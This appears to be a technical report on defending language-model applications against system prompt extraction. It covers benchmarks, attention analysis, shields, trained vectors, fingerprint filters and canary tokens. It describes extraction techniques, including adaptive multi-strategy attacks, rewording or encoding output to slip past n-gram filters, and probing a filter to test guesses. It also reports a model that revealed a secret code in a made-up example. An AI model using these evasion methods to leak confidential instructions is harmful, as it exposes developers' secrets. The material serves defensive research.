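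### Why LeakBench found so much leakage

Yang and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with LeakBench, a benchmark they built to test defences. It contains 50 system prompts from public collections and 200 attack queries for each of three open models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct). The attack queries include requests collected by security enthusiasts, handwritten attacks from earlier research and queries optimised by PLeak. The benchmark also includes about 100 ordinary queries per prompt to test whether the application still works as intended.

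GPT-4.1 scores each attack's output from 1 to 10 for how much of the prompt it reveals, and a separate model measures semantic similarity. GPT-4.1 also gives each answer to an ordinary query two usability scores from 1 to 10. The first measures how useful the answer is and how well it follows the system prompt, and the second measures how closely it matches the undefended application's answer.

With a secrecy instruction in the prompt, the average leakage score was 4.7 on Llama-2, 6.1 on Llama-3.1 and 5.8 on Mistral. The disagreement with Das and colleagues has more to do with how each study measured leakage and which attacks it used than with the choice of models, since both studies tested a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters.

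On LeakBench, the defended Llama-3.1's outputs had an average similarity to the prompt of 0.68. Das and colleagues would have counted an output at that level as a failed attack because it falls below their 0.9 threshold, even if it revealed most of the prompt's content. But the average could also come from a mixture of complete leaks and refusals, in which case many outputs would pass the threshold.

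*PSM* offers clearer evidence because it scores the same outputs in two ways. When GPT-5-mini received polite requests for long system prompts, none of its outputs matched 90 per cent of a prompt's words in order, with or without a secrecy instruction. However, a judging model found the prompt's meaning in 54 per cent of outputs without the instruction and 40 per cent with it. A developer who checked only for copied text would have thought these prompts safe even without the instruction.

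The same study shows how much the results depend on the attacks. It took 30 of its prompts from the collection of longer prompts that Das and colleagues used. Even with a direct instruction not to reveal the prompt, GPT-4.1-mini produced near-verbatim leaks in 49 per cent of cases, averaged over 59 attack templates from the Raccoon benchmark. Das and colleagues had found no successful attacks on the full GPT-4.1. Model size and the wording of the instruction probably explain some of this gap, but hardly all of it.

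All three of Das and colleagues' attacks openly asked for the system prompt, which is the kind of request a secrecy instruction tells the model to refuse. LeakBench also includes queries that ask the model to read out everything it has seen, without mentioning a system prompt. Direct requests are easier to refuse than indirect ones. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) started with 80 prompts containing sensitive material, and for 46 of them, every model tested consistently refused direct requests. The study then used these 46 to test whether asking for the prompt in a particular format would work where direct requests had failed.

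LeakBench's main comparison also has no score for undefended models. It therefore shows how much models leak despite a defensive instruction, but not how much the instruction reduces leakage. In a separate test with other queries, undefended Llama-3.1 scored between 6.1 and 7.5, so the benefit of an instruction may be small.

Attackers who adapt to the model's answers reduce that benefit further. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent that chose among 28 extraction strategies based on what had worked so far. On four frontier models, a plain secrecy instruction reduced the quality of the extracted prompts, measured by semantic similarity, by only 6.0 per cent. Adding a description of known attack types to the system prompt reduced it by 18.4 per cent.

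Even a very specific prohibition can fail, as it did with most models in the Nevan study. Serpa and colleagues print a conversation in which the model made up an example of a badly defended assistant reciting the real secret code. The model then wrote that a properly defended system would have rejected the request.

A secrecy instruction is still worth including because it takes only one sentence and often stops people who simply ask. It is unlikely to stop someone who tries several different approaches.

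### Attention drift

Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures in attention, the mechanism by which a model decides how much each earlier token influences the next one. At each step, an attention head computes a query vector q for the token it is generating and compares it with a key vector k_i for each earlier token i. The result of the comparison is a number known as a logit:

ℓ_i = q · k_i / √d_k

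Here d_k is the number of dimensions in the key vectors. A function called the softmax then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1:

a_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

To see how a secrecy instruction and an attack query compete for attention, Yang and colleagues defined the defence attention ratio:

DAR = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

A_def is the average attention the output gives to each token of the secrecy instruction, and A_adv is the same average for the attack query. A ratio of 0.5 means both get equal attention per token. For each of LeakBench's three models, the team combined 10 system prompts, 200 attack queries and 100 secrecy instructions into 200,000 test cases, and used GPT-4.1 to judge which attacks succeeded.

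Successful attacks tended to have lower ratios than failed ones, and the difference was already visible at the first token of the answer. Yang and colleagues call this shift away from the instruction "attention drift". They traced the calculation to see where the shift arises. The model's internal representations of the two groups of tokens differed very little in magnitude, and the key vectors differed only slightly. The first clear difference was in the logits. Their explanation is that the query vector reflects what the model is about to write, which is usually closer in meaning to the user's request than to a rule in the system prompt.

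The softmax enlarges the difference because it is exponential: adding 1 to a logit multiplies the token's weight by about 2.7 before the weights are scaled to add up to 1. Most logits in the experiment were negative, so a small number of tokens with higher logits received much of the attention. On Llama-2, 1.54 per cent of the attack tokens and 1.39 per cent of the instruction tokens had logits of zero or more, with averages of 0.335 and 0.242. If ρ is the share of such tokens in a group, μ their average logit and n the group's total number of tokens, the ratio of attention is approximately

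P_adv / P_def ≈ exp(μ_adv − μ_def) × (n_adv ρ_adv) / (n_def ρ_def)

For groups of equal size on Llama-2, this gives 1.10 × 1.11, or about 1.2, so the attack query gets roughly a fifth more attention than the instruction. The same calculation gives 1.2 for Llama-3.1 and 1.6 for Mistral.

These advantages are modest, yet Yang and colleagues describe the attack tokens as dominating. The real gap could be wider, because averages may hide a few very high logits, which the softmax would enlarge most. But the paper's formula and averages alone do not explain the extreme cases, in which the instruction received almost no attention.

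The analysis shows that low attention to the instruction correlates with successful attacks, but not that one causes the other. A model that is already going to comply with an attack might pay less attention to the instruction as a result. The analysis also covers only three small open models and calculates the ratio from only their last layer. Attention drift is a plausible explanation for why these models leak, but there is no evidence yet that it applies to the much larger models behind most commercial products.

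### Decoys and better-worded instructions

In *Why Are My Prompts Leaked?*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that when Llama-2 leaked a prompt exactly, 8 to 10 of its attention heads linked words in the prompt directly to their copies in the output. They suggest that removing these heads might prevent leaks, but they did not test this. Removing them could also damage the model's ability to quote a customer's own text.

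Some defences add text to the prompt that is meant to disrupt copying, such as random tokens, a long meaningless prefix, or an instruction not to refer to more than 20 words at a time. The best known is the decoy prompt, a false instruction for the attacker to find. For example, the railway's developer could add a line describing the assistant as a hotel guide before the real prompt.

On Llama-2, attackers extracted 37 per cent of undefended prompts completely, compared with 29 per cent of those with a plain secrecy instruction, 9 per cent with a decoy and 6 per cent with the meaningless prefix. Decoys did much worse in later tests. On LeakBench, prompts with a decoy leaked more than prompts with a plain instruction on two of the three models. In *PSM*'s tests of GPT-4o-mini, adding a decoy increased near-verbatim leaks in all six combinations of prompts and attacks, in one case from 21 to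 31 per cent.

A decoy prompt can deceive an attacker who confirms a result by repeating the extraction, because the false text is in the model's input and will come back every time. But if the decoy for a railway's assistant describes hotel booking, someone who has used the assistant to buy train tickets will notice the mismatch. If the model outputs its entire input, the attacker also gets the real prompt.

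*PSM* uses only plain text and searches for wording that works. It adds a short "shield" to the end of the developer's prompt, which it otherwise leaves unchanged. First, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes five shields. A program scores each one by testing it with 50 attack queries and a set of ordinary ones. GPT-4o-mini then receives the ten best shields so far, along with their scores, and writes five new ones. The search runs for up to ten rounds, so it can use about 2,500 attack queries for a single prompt.

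The score for leakage combines the LCS recall r_a of all the attacks a:

L = (1/β) log Σ_a exp(β r_a), with β = 10

L is a smoothed version of the highest recall among the 50 attacks, so the most successful attack counts far more than the others. If a shield makes ordinary answers noticeably worse, the program adds a large penalty. The search can stop early when L falls below 0.65. L is never lower than the highest recall, so every attack then recovers less than 65 per cent of the prompt. The highest recall may be much lower than that, since L is 0.39 even if all 50 attacks recover nothing.

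The shields worked well against attacks that the search had not used. Across 59 Raccoon templates, the judging model flagged leaks in 5 per cent of GPT-4.1-mini's outputs with a shield, 51 per cent with a plain instruction and 59 per cent with no defence. The highest rate for any shielded model in the main comparison was 13 per cent. The wording of a secrecy instruction evidently matters a great deal, since the shield and the plain instruction are both text at the end of a prompt.

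*PSM* did not test attackers who adapt to the shield or work over several turns. Its usability measure is also rather weak. It compares answers with ones written by GPT-4o, and some models scored better with the shield than without it. A booking assistant could score well and still break an instruction, for example by offering someone 80 pounds without asking a supervisor.

### Replacing the prompt with trained vectors

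Text defences leave the system prompt in the model's input, where the model can still copy it. PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the text and use trained vectors instead. A model converts every token into a vector before processing it, and PromptObfuscation replaces the prompt's vectors with a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors trained until the model behaves much as it did with the original text. These vectors don't correspond to readable words. SysVec puts its trained vectors into the model's intermediate layers instead.

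Both methods leak very little because there is no text to copy. On LeakBench they scored between 1.1 and 2.0, where 1 is the lowest possible leakage score. However, the application works much less well. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training on a limited number of examples, which can't cover everything a complex prompt says. For example, if none of the training questions involved a refund, the vectors might not preserve the railway's 50-pound limit.

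LeakBench may exaggerate this problem for PromptObfuscation. Yang and colleagues trained its vectors on TruthfulQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and a developer could presumably get better results by training on questions from the application's customers.

Yang and colleagues' own method, AREA, keeps the original prompt. After it comes a secrecy instruction that includes a fixed refusal sentence, then eight trained vectors, and finally the user's query. Training changes only the eight vectors, which it chooses to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

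λ_t L_t + λ_b L_b + λ_u L_u

L_t is high when the first token of the answer gives little attention to the secrecy instruction compared with the user's query. L_b is high when the model is unlikely to respond to an attack with the refusal sentence. L_u is high when the defence changes the model's answers to ordinary queries.

The results on LeakBench are below, as ranges across the three models. PromptObfuscation ran on only two of them.

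| Defence | Leakage (1–10) | Usefulness (1–10) | Match with undefended answers (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy instruction | 4.7–6.1 | 6.6–7.6 | 6.6–7.3 |
| Random tokens | 5.4–6.0 | 6.0–7.2 | 6.8–7.0 |
| Meaningless prefix | 5.6–5.7 | 6.3–7.4 | 7.0–7.3 |
| Decoy | 5.3–6.2 | 6.3–7.2 | 6.6–6.8 |
| 20-word limit | 6.1–7.1 | 7.1–7.6 | 6.7–7.1 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.1 | 4.3–5.3 | 4.5–5.2 |
| SysVec | 1.1–2.0 | 4.0–4.4 | 5.0–5.6 |
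| AREA | 1.4–2.1 | 6.3–7.1 | 6.3–6.9 |

(LeakBench also covers PromptKeeper, which checks outputs for signs of a leak.)

AREA leaks almost as little as the methods that remove the prompt, and its usability is close to that of a plain secrecy instruction. The same team created the method and the benchmark, though, so independent confirmation would be useful. Removing the attention penalty from training made AREA leak more, which is the best evidence so far that attention has a causal role. Removing the refusal penalty weakened the defence slightly more, so attention is only part of the explanation.

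AREA also held up fairly well on Llama-3.1 when attackers knew how it worked. In the hardest test, a language model kept rewriting its attack queries, and the researchers picked the best results by comparing them with the true prompt. After 90 rounds of five queries each, semantic similarity had risen to about 0.67, nearly the same as on LeakBench with only a secrecy instruction. Most of these leaks were paraphrases. A real attacker couldn't compare results with the true prompt, although a confidence estimator like the one Zhang and colleagues trained might partly substitute for that comparison.

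All three vector methods require access to the model itself. Training needs the model's weights to calculate how small changes to the vectors affect the output, and running the application involves feeding the vectors into the model alongside ordinary text. A platform that hosts its own models can do this, as can a company that runs an open model on its own servers. Training AREA for one system prompt took about 9 minutes on a single high-end GPU, compared with 12 to 39 minutes for the other two methods. Because the training is specific to a prompt, a platform with thousands of applications would have to repeat it for each one, and probably again whenever a developer changed the prompt substantially.

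An agent framework may not accept vectors, even when the defender has the model's weights. Yang and colleagues ran into this when they tried AREA and PromptObfuscation on three agents, and had to convert the vectors into ordinary tokens. AREA still worked in all three. PromptObfuscation preserved the behaviour of an agent with a simple persona, but not of one with many rules or one that had to search documents.

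Most developers who use a model through an API can send it only text. They can write a better secrecy instruction or search for a shield as *PSM* does, but the prompt stays in the input, where the model can copy it. Any further protection has to come from checking the model's output before the user sees it.

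## Matching outputs against registered fingerprints of the prompt

An output filter that looks for runs of words from the system prompt works very well against attacks that ask for the exact text. Zhang and colleagues simulated a service that returned an empty answer whenever the output shared any run of five words with the prompt. With this filter, their original attack no longer extracted any prompts from Vicuna 1.5 (13B), GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. However, the filter would block many harmless answers, and an attacker can get around it by having the model change a few words. Adjusting the filter to reduce one of these problems usually makes the other worse.

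### Registering the prompt and checking an answer

The developer registers the system prompt before deploying the agent. A program first normalises the text by putting it in lower case and removing punctuation and extra spaces, so that formatting differences don't prevent a match. It then cuts the text into overlapping n-grams. The first three five-word n-grams in the railway's prompt are "you are ada the booking", "are ada the booking assistant" and "ada the booking assistant of". A prompt of N words has N − n + 1 n-grams, so the railway's 20-word prompt has 16.

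Next, the program computes a hash of each n-gram. A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same input. The calculation includes a secret key, so that someone who steals the codes can't test guesses against them. The program stores the 16 hashes as a set under the agent's name, and this set is the fingerprint:

F(x) = { H_k(g) : g is an n-gram of the normalised text x }

Here H_k is the hash function with the secret key k. When the agent produces an output y, the filter computes F(y) with the same normalisation and the same key. It then calculates the containment score, which is the share of the prompt's hashes that also occur in the output:

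C = |F(p) ∩ F(y)| / |F(p)|

If C reaches a set threshold, the filter can respond in several ways:

- It can log the match and let the answer through. This is a sensible way to start, because it shows the developer what the filter would have blocked.
- It can redact the matching words. The rest of the answer survives, including any words of the prompt that the attacker had the model alter.
- It can block the answer and send a refusal or nothing at all, as in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues.
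- It can have the model write a new answer. A harmless answer then gets a second chance, but the user waits longer and the filter has to check the new text too.

### From duplicate web pages to confidential documents

The containment score comes from research on duplicate documents. In *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, Broder wanted to find near-identical web pages without comparing every pair in full. He called the n-grams "shingles" and tested his method on more than 30 million pages collected by the search engine AltaVista.

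Broder defined two measures. Containment divides the number of shared n-grams by the number in one document, so it shows how much of that document appears in the other. Resemblance divides by the number of distinct n-grams in the two documents combined, so it is high only if the documents are similar as a whole. A leak filter needs containment, because if a 200-word answer includes the railway's entire prompt, containment of the prompt is 100 per cent but resemblance is only 16/196, or about 8 per cent.

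A filter can also divide the number of shared n-grams by the number of n-grams in the output. *PRISM* (2026), which detects secrets leaking between agents, does this with n-grams of three items. The result would again be 8 per cent for the 200-word answer. But if the output is only the railway's refund sentence, this measure gives 100 per cent, whereas containment gives 44 per cent. A filter that calculates both measures could therefore catch short excerpts as well as whole prompts hidden in long answers.

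Large collections of documents produce many hashes, so search engines and plagiarism checkers usually keep only some of them. A simple method is to keep every hash divisible by a number such as 50. Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (*Winnowing*, 2003) tried this on 500,000 web pages and found a passage of more than 29,900 characters in which no hash qualified, so a copy of that passage would have gone undetected.

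Winnowing slides a window along the sequence of n-gram hashes and keeps the smallest hash in each window. Neighbouring windows often share the same smallest hash, so it keeps only about 2/(w + 1) of the hashes, where w is the number of hashes in a window. Any run of at least w + n − 1 words that appears in both texts is certain to produce a match, where n is the number of words in each n-gram. With five-word n-grams and windows of four hashes, winnowing would keep about 40 per cent of the hashes and detect any copied run of at least eight words.

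A system prompt is small enough that a developer can store all of its hashes. At eight bytes per hash, a prompt of 27,000 words, about the longest in Johnson's collection, needs around 216 kilobytes. Storing every hash also makes the containment score exact, whereas a sample gives only an estimate.

Companies use similar fingerprints to stop confidential documents from leaving by e-mail or file sharing, a practice called data-loss prevention. Microsoft's Purview service can block outgoing e-mails that contain filled-in copies of a form, such as a patent application, once an administrator has uploaded a blank copy. The administrator chooses how much of the text must match, between 30 and 90 per cent. The form must have at least 256 characters, so the railway's prompt, with 125, would be too short. *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software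 in finance, recommends hashed fingerprints for confidential data that a company sends to an outside language model.

Researchers also use "fingerprint" for methods of identifying a model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), a model's owner trains it to give particular responses to certain queries. If a suspect model gives enough of the same responses, the owner concludes that it derives from the original. A prompt fingerprint instead shows whether an output contains a particular text, whichever model wrote the output.

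### Why the hashes need a secret key

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but anyone can hash a guess and look for the result in the stored set. Microsoft states that the original document can't be reconstructed from the hash in Purview. This is reasonable for a single hash of a long document, because an attacker would have to guess the whole text at once, but it doesn't hold for unkeyed hashes of short n-grams.

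Guessing a five-word n-gram from nothing is hard because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10²⁰ combinations. But the n-grams overlap, so an attacker who knows four consecutive words needs to guess only one more. Suppose the railway's assistant greets customers with "I'm Ada, the booking assistant of Northwind Rail." The attacker takes the last four words, adds each of the 10,000 words in turn and hashes the results. When the added word is "never", the hash is in the stored set. The attacker then moves one word along and repeats this. If all the words are in the vocabulary, recovering the other 13 words of the prompt takes at most 130,000 hashes, which a laptop can compute in a fraction of a second.

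Short character n-grams are even easier to guess. With 26 letters, ten digits and a space, there are fewer than 1.9 million possible runs of four characters, so an attacker can hash them all.

A secret key prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have it. The developer should store the key separately from the fingerprints, so that a stolen database or backup is useless on its own. Someone who takes over the filter gets both, because the filter needs the key to hash every output.

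Keyed hashes are most useful when a separate service checks the outputs of many agents, because the service then doesn't need to store their prompts. They add little when the filter runs inside the application. The application has to send the plain prompt to the model with every request, so an attacker who breaks into it can read the prompt anyway.

Hashes must also be long enough to avoid collisions, in which two different n-grams get the same code. With 32-bit hashes, about one 1,000-word answer in 160 would accidentally match a fingerprint containing 27,000 hashes. This would practically never happen with 64-bit hashes, which Schleimer and colleagues chose for their web experiment for the same reason.

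A Bloom filter stores a set compactly, but with more false matches. *Data Portraits* (2023) used one to record which n-grams occurred in a collection of training data, and measured 7 false matches per 10,000 n-grams. That rate was acceptable there because the false matches were isolated, while copied text produces a series of matches. But at the same rate, about half of 1,000-word answers would contain at least one false match, so a leak filter that blocks on a single match would be unusable. Using more space lowers the rate, and a system prompt is too small for saving space to be worthwhile.

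### What a changed word does to the score

Each word in the middle of a text belongs to n different n-grams. If the railway's assistant outputs its whole prompt with "500" in place of "50", five of the 16 n-grams no longer match, and the containment score falls to 11/16, or 69 per cent.

Now suppose the attacker has the model change every fifth word:

> You are Ada, the ticketing assistant of Northwind Rail. Don't offer refunds above 50 GBP without approval from a manager.

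Every n-gram of the original contains one of the four changed words, so the score is 0/16. The LCS recall is still 80 per cent, because 16 of the 20 words remain in the right order, and a reader learns practically everything in the prompt. It takes at least four substitutions to bring the score to zero, since three could remove at most 15 n-grams. Translation and encoding also defeat this kind of matching, often with less effort.

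Reordering lowers the containment score much less. If the assistant outputs its two sentences in reverse, only the four n-grams that cross the boundary between them disappear. The containment score is then 12/16, or 75 per cent, compared with an LCS recall of 55 per cent.

Harmless answers can match too. Suppose a customer asks about refunds and the assistant replies, "Northwind cannot pay refunds above 50 pounds without approval from a supervisor." The last nine words also occur in the prompt, so five of the prompt's 16 n-grams match. A rule that blocks any output with at least one match would withhold both this answer and the greeting with Ada's name, which matches three n-grams. It might block that greeting at the start of every conversation.

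### Choosing the length of the n-grams and the threshold

Longer n-grams produce fewer accidental matches but are more sensitive to changed words. The table gives the containment scores of six outputs at three n-gram lengths.

| Output | 3 words | 5 words | 8 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy with "500" for "50" | 83% | 69% | 46% |
| Copy with every fifth word changed | 44% | 0% | 0% |
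| Refund sentence alone | 50% | 44% | 31% |
| Honest answer about refunds | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| Greeting followed by the honest answer | 67% | 50% | 15% |

With five-word n-grams, a threshold of 40 per cent flags the leaked refund sentence and lets the honest answer through. But if the assistant introduces itself before giving the honest answer, the score rises to 50 per cent, higher than the leaked sentence's score, and no threshold can flag the leak without also flagging the honest answer. Eight-word n-grams can separate the two with a threshold of 25 per cent, but they miss more of the altered copies.

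Schleimer and colleagues found a fairly sharp threshold for n-gram length when they ran MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism, mainly in programming assignments. At the threshold, most matches came from copying, but slightly shorter n-grams produced many obvious false positives. The right length depended on the type of document, and they found it by trying values on sample data, without a formal experiment. For web pages they used n-grams of 50 characters, roughly eight or nine English words.

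Experience with MOSS may not carry over to a leak filter. MOSS ranks its matches by size and shows them to a teacher, who can dismiss a coincidence. A filter has to classify each output without human review, usually in milliseconds. A customer-service agent is also supposed to talk about the subjects in its prompt, so many of the prompt's phrases will recur in good answers.

Like LCS recall, the containment score can miss large excerpts from long prompts. With a threshold of 40 per cent, an attacker could extract more than 10,000 words of a 27,000-word prompt without triggering the filter. A better design would register each section of a long prompt separately, or add a rule that flags any unbroken run of, say, 20 matching words. The filter that Das and colleagues tested used a rule of this kind.

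A password or API key needs its own check, whatever the matching threshold. It usually counts as a single word, so an answer that reveals it without the surrounding words matches no five-word n-grams. The developer can register the password or key by itself and block any output that contains it, as with a canary token, but it is better to remove it from the prompt.

A low threshold also lets attackers test guesses. If the filter blocks on a single match, an attacker can ask the model to write a possible five-word phrase from the prompt and see whether the answer is blocked. Keyed hashes don't prevent this, because the filter hashes the guess for the attacker. Serpa and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that refused to repeat fragments of the secret code. A higher threshold makes each blocked answer less informative.

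### Text that the agent may quote

A better way to deal with harmless matches is to remove the n-grams that the agent has good reason to use. Plagiarism checkers have the same problem with material that a teacher gives to the whole class. In MOSS, Schleimer and colleagues fingerprint that material separately and discard any match with it.

The railway could exclude its greeting and the refund rule as it appears in the terms for customers. Excluding the greeting removes three n-grams and excluding the refund rule removes five, which leaves eight in the fingerprint. The greeting and the honest answer now score zero, even together, while a full leak still scores 100 per cent. The refund sentence alone scores 2/8, because "never offer refunds above 50" and "offer refunds above 50 pounds" are still in the set. With these exclusions, even the strict rule of one match works on all three examples.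 The filter no longer detects the excluded text, but customers are allowed to see that text.

Developers can exclude public help pages, standard refusals and product names in the same way. They can also have the filter ignore any n-gram that occurs in the user's message. If a customer pastes a paragraph and asks for corrections, the assistant will repeat much of it, but the customer learns nothing new. Ignoring these n-grams also stops attackers from testing a guess by typing it and having the model repeat it, though they might still get the model to assemble the phrase from pieces.

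Excluding n-grams that have another known source doesn't remove every coincidental match. *Counterfactual Likelihood Tests for Indirect Influence in Private Reasoning Channels* (2026) tried n-gram matching on a related problem, in which a model plays two roles working on the same task and one role should not have access to the other's private reasoning. Matching four-item n-grams indicated 84 per cent leakage even when the private text was masked. Most of the overlap was legitimate, because both roles used the same formulas, terms and intermediate facts. After the researchers removed n-grams found in the task and earlier public messages, the masked version still scored 54 per cent, against 64 per cent for the unmasked version.

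A booking assistant's replies probably share less text with its prompt than two attempts at the same mathematics problem share with each other. Even so, a developer can't foresee every harmless phrase that will appear in both the replies and the prompt. The best source for a list of phrases to exclude is a log of the filter's matches on ordinary conversations.

### When the prompt changes

A fingerprint covers only the version of the prompt it was made from. If the railway raises its refund limit from 50 to 75 pounds and forgets to register the new prompt, an exact copy of the new text scores 69 per cent, and a filter with a threshold of 70 per cent lets it through. If the railway rewrites the prompt completely, the old fingerprint can't detect copies of the new one.

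The safest approach is to register a new prompt's fingerprint in the same automated process that deploys the prompt, so that nobody has to remember to do it. The old fingerprint should stay active for a while, because conversations that began before the change may still contain the old prompt. If the old prompt is still confidential, there is little reason to delete its fingerprint.

Many prompts also contain parts that change automatically, such as the current date or the customer's name. If the registered text contains yesterday's date, n-grams that include it won't match. The program can leave these fields out and build n-grams only from the fixed text on either side. Registering the customer's name could also cause false matches, since the assistant is likely to use it in ordinary answers.

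### Streamed answers

Most chat products stream their answers, displaying the text as the model generates it. A filter that checks only complete answers either makes the user wait for the whole text or detects a leak after the user has seen it.

If one matching five-word n-gram is enough to block a streamed response, a filter can keep the match from reaching the user by holding back four words. It releases each word only after checking the next four. When a fifth matching word completes an n-gram, the filter can stop the stream before the user sees the first four. This delays the output by four words plus the filter's processing time. If the rule instead requires a run of 20 matching words, the filter has to hold back 19.

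A threshold set as a share of the whole prompt is much less suitable for streaming, because the filter would have to hold back enough text to reach it. At 40 per cent, that is about ten words for the railway's prompt, but thousands for the longest commercial prompts. A filter that scores each chunk of an answer separately can fail completely, because a long prompt may spread over many chunks without reaching the threshold in any of them. The filter should add up the matches over the whole answer and include n-grams that cross chunk boundaries.

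ISMS Copilot's *SSE Redaction* (2026) describes a different compromise. ISMS Copilot, an assistant for information-security compliance, sends text to the user immediately. A program collects the streamed text and checks it at regular intervals for distinctive phrases from the system prompt. When it finds enough of them, the server signals the user's browser to replace the answer with a refusal and also replaces the copy saved in the database.

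The developers accept that an attacker sees part of the prompt for a few seconds, but argue that these fragments are too incomplete to be reliable. That seems optimistic, because an attacker can record what the server sends to the browser, and replacing the text on screen doesn't change the recording. Buffering some of the text would avoid this problem, but the developers rejected it because even a two-second delay would be noticeable. Holding back 20 words would usually cause a much shorter delay, though the filter would then have to detect leaks from much less text.

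A bug in ISMS Copilot also shows how easily such a filter can fail unnoticed. The check was meant to stop the stream by raising an error, but the surrounding code treated every error as badly formatted data, logged it and carried on. The logs showed repeated leak detections while the server sent the entire prompt to the user and saved it. The developers' tests had passed because the test environment handled the error differently from the live system. Developers should therefore deliberately trigger a leak in the live product and check what reaches the browser.

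### What existing tools do

The developer tools that are easiest to find use simpler methods than keyed fingerprints. The open-source program garak, which tests language models for weaknesses, measures the share of the prompt's character n-grams that occur in an output, using runs of four characters by default. Testers use it with known prompts in planned tests to measure how much a model leaks. It doesn't filter live traffic, so a false alarm takes up some of a tester's time but doesn't affect a customer.

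Such short n-grams can still match when some words are changed. By a rough count, the railway prompt with every fifth word changed scores about 70 per cent, compared with zero for five-word n-grams. But the score for the honest answer about refunds also rises, from 31 to about 50 per cent, and any long English text will contain many of the same four-character runs. garak also gives a score of 0.95 to any output that is entirely an exact piece of the prompt, however short, perhaps because the model reached its length limit. The refund sentence on its own would therefore count as a nearly complete leak.

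Guardrails AI's *Detect System Prompt Leakage* (2026) is a component for live applications. It scores the similarity between the output and the plain prompt from 0 to 100, and reports a leak above 40. By default it takes no action, but developers can set it to block the answer or ask the model for another. In the documentation's example, the prompt is "You are a helpful assistant." and the output "I am a helpful assistant." fails the check, though this is an ordinary thing for a chatbot to write. Such coincidences should be less common with a longer and more distinctive prompt.

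ZeroLeaks offers an open-source library that looks for matching four-grams and compares the vocabularies of the prompt and the answer to catch paraphrases. This comparison measures resemblance, so if the library applies it to the whole answer, a paraphrased prompt inside a long reply will probably fall below the 25 per cent threshold. By default the library collects a streamed answer in full before checking it, but developers can switch to chunks of about 8,000 characters or turn off checking for streams. The library can also check the arguments that an agent passes to its tools.

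Another small scanner, *system-prompt-leak-scan*, flags outputs that contain the full prompt, typical phrases such as "My system prompt is", or at least 60 per cent of the prompt's words in any order. The last rule could easily flag a good answer. If Ada introduces herself as the Northwind Rail assistant and then quotes the refund rule, her answer can contain 14 of the prompt's 20 words, or 70 per cent. The scanner also accepts a list of "fingerprints", but these are unhashed phrases that the developer selects.

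| Tool | What it compares with the output | When it reports a match |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Known test prompt | Gives a score from 0 to 1 for shared character n-grams |
| Guardrails AI | Plain prompt | Similarity above 40 out of 100 |
| ZeroLeaks | Plain prompt | N-gram score of 0.7, or vocabulary overlap of 0.25 |
| *system-prompt-leak-scan* | Plain prompt and chosen phrases | Full copy, 60% of the words, or a chosen phrase |
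| ISMS Copilot | Chosen phrases | A secret number of phrases |
| Microsoft Purview | Hash of a registered document | 30–90% of the text, or an exact match |

Of these, only Microsoft's documentation describes storing a hash, and it covers Purview, a service for office documents. The others work with plain text, which is reasonable for a library that runs inside the application. A company that sends its prompts to an outside filtering service has more reason to worry about how that service stores them. Enkrypt AI documents such a service, which returns a similarity score for submitted text, but marks it as currently unavailable.

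The documentation for these tools doesn't give a measured false-positive rate or the share of real leaks caught. ZeroLeaks publishes only speed measurements, which are under three milliseconds for outputs of up to about 8,000 characters. ISMS Copilot claims that its method leaves 99.99 per cent of conversations undisturbed, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from. Zhang and colleagues measured how well their filter stopped attacks, but gave no figure for harmless answers. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* measures both kinds of error, but its defence, AdvGuard, examines the user's queries rather than the model's outputs.

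A developer therefore has to measure the false-positive rate on the product's own conversations, and even a low rate can be a problem because real leaks are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is a leak, and the filter catches every leak but also flags one harmless answer in 1,000. It will then raise about ten false alarms for every real leak. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-positive rate is below one in 1,000, the developer needs to test about 3,000 harmless answers and get no false alarms. A busy product can collect that many in a day by running the filter in logging mode, though someone has to read the flagged answers to find out which were real leaks.

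## Canary tokens

Fingerprint matching causes false alarms because harmless answers often share phrases with the system prompt. A canary token is a random string that the developer adds to the prompt so that a filter can search for it in every output. An ordinary answer has practically no chance of containing the string, so finding it is strong evidence of a leak. Its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a model can recite its instructions and leave the canary out. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025) found that this happened almost every time with two open-source tools, Vigil and Rebuff.

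Canary tokens come from ordinary computer security, where they are often fake passwords or access keys that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. If someone uses one, the owner knows there is an intruder. According to Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025), the software company found the trail of an attacker this way after one of its automated GitHub workflows was exploited in April 2025.

### Planting the string and searching for it

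Vigil's *Security scanner for LLM prompts* documents a typical version. A program generates 16 random hexadecimal characters (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), encloses them in punctuation and puts them in front of the system prompt. Without the punctuation, the railway's prompt might then begin:

> 9c41e07ab35d286f You are Ada, the booking assistant of Northwind Rail.

The application sends this longer prompt to the model and searches each answer for the 16 characters. If they appear, it can block the answer. Vigil and Rebuff can also save the user's query in a database of known attacks, which helps them recognise similar queries later.

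Vigil can also use canaries to detect attacks that divert the model from its task. For this use, the prompt includes an instruction to put the canary in every answer, so a missing canary suggests that the model is no longer following its instructions.

### The odds of a chance match

Each of the 16 characters has 16 possible values, so there are 16¹⁶, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible canaries. A 16-character string can start at 985 different places in an answer of 1,000 characters. The chance that an answer contains the canary by coincidence is therefore at most

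985 / 16¹⁶ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

At a billion such answers a day, a chance match would occur on average about once every 50,000 years. This holds even if the answers are full of hexadecimal codes, because the canary is random.

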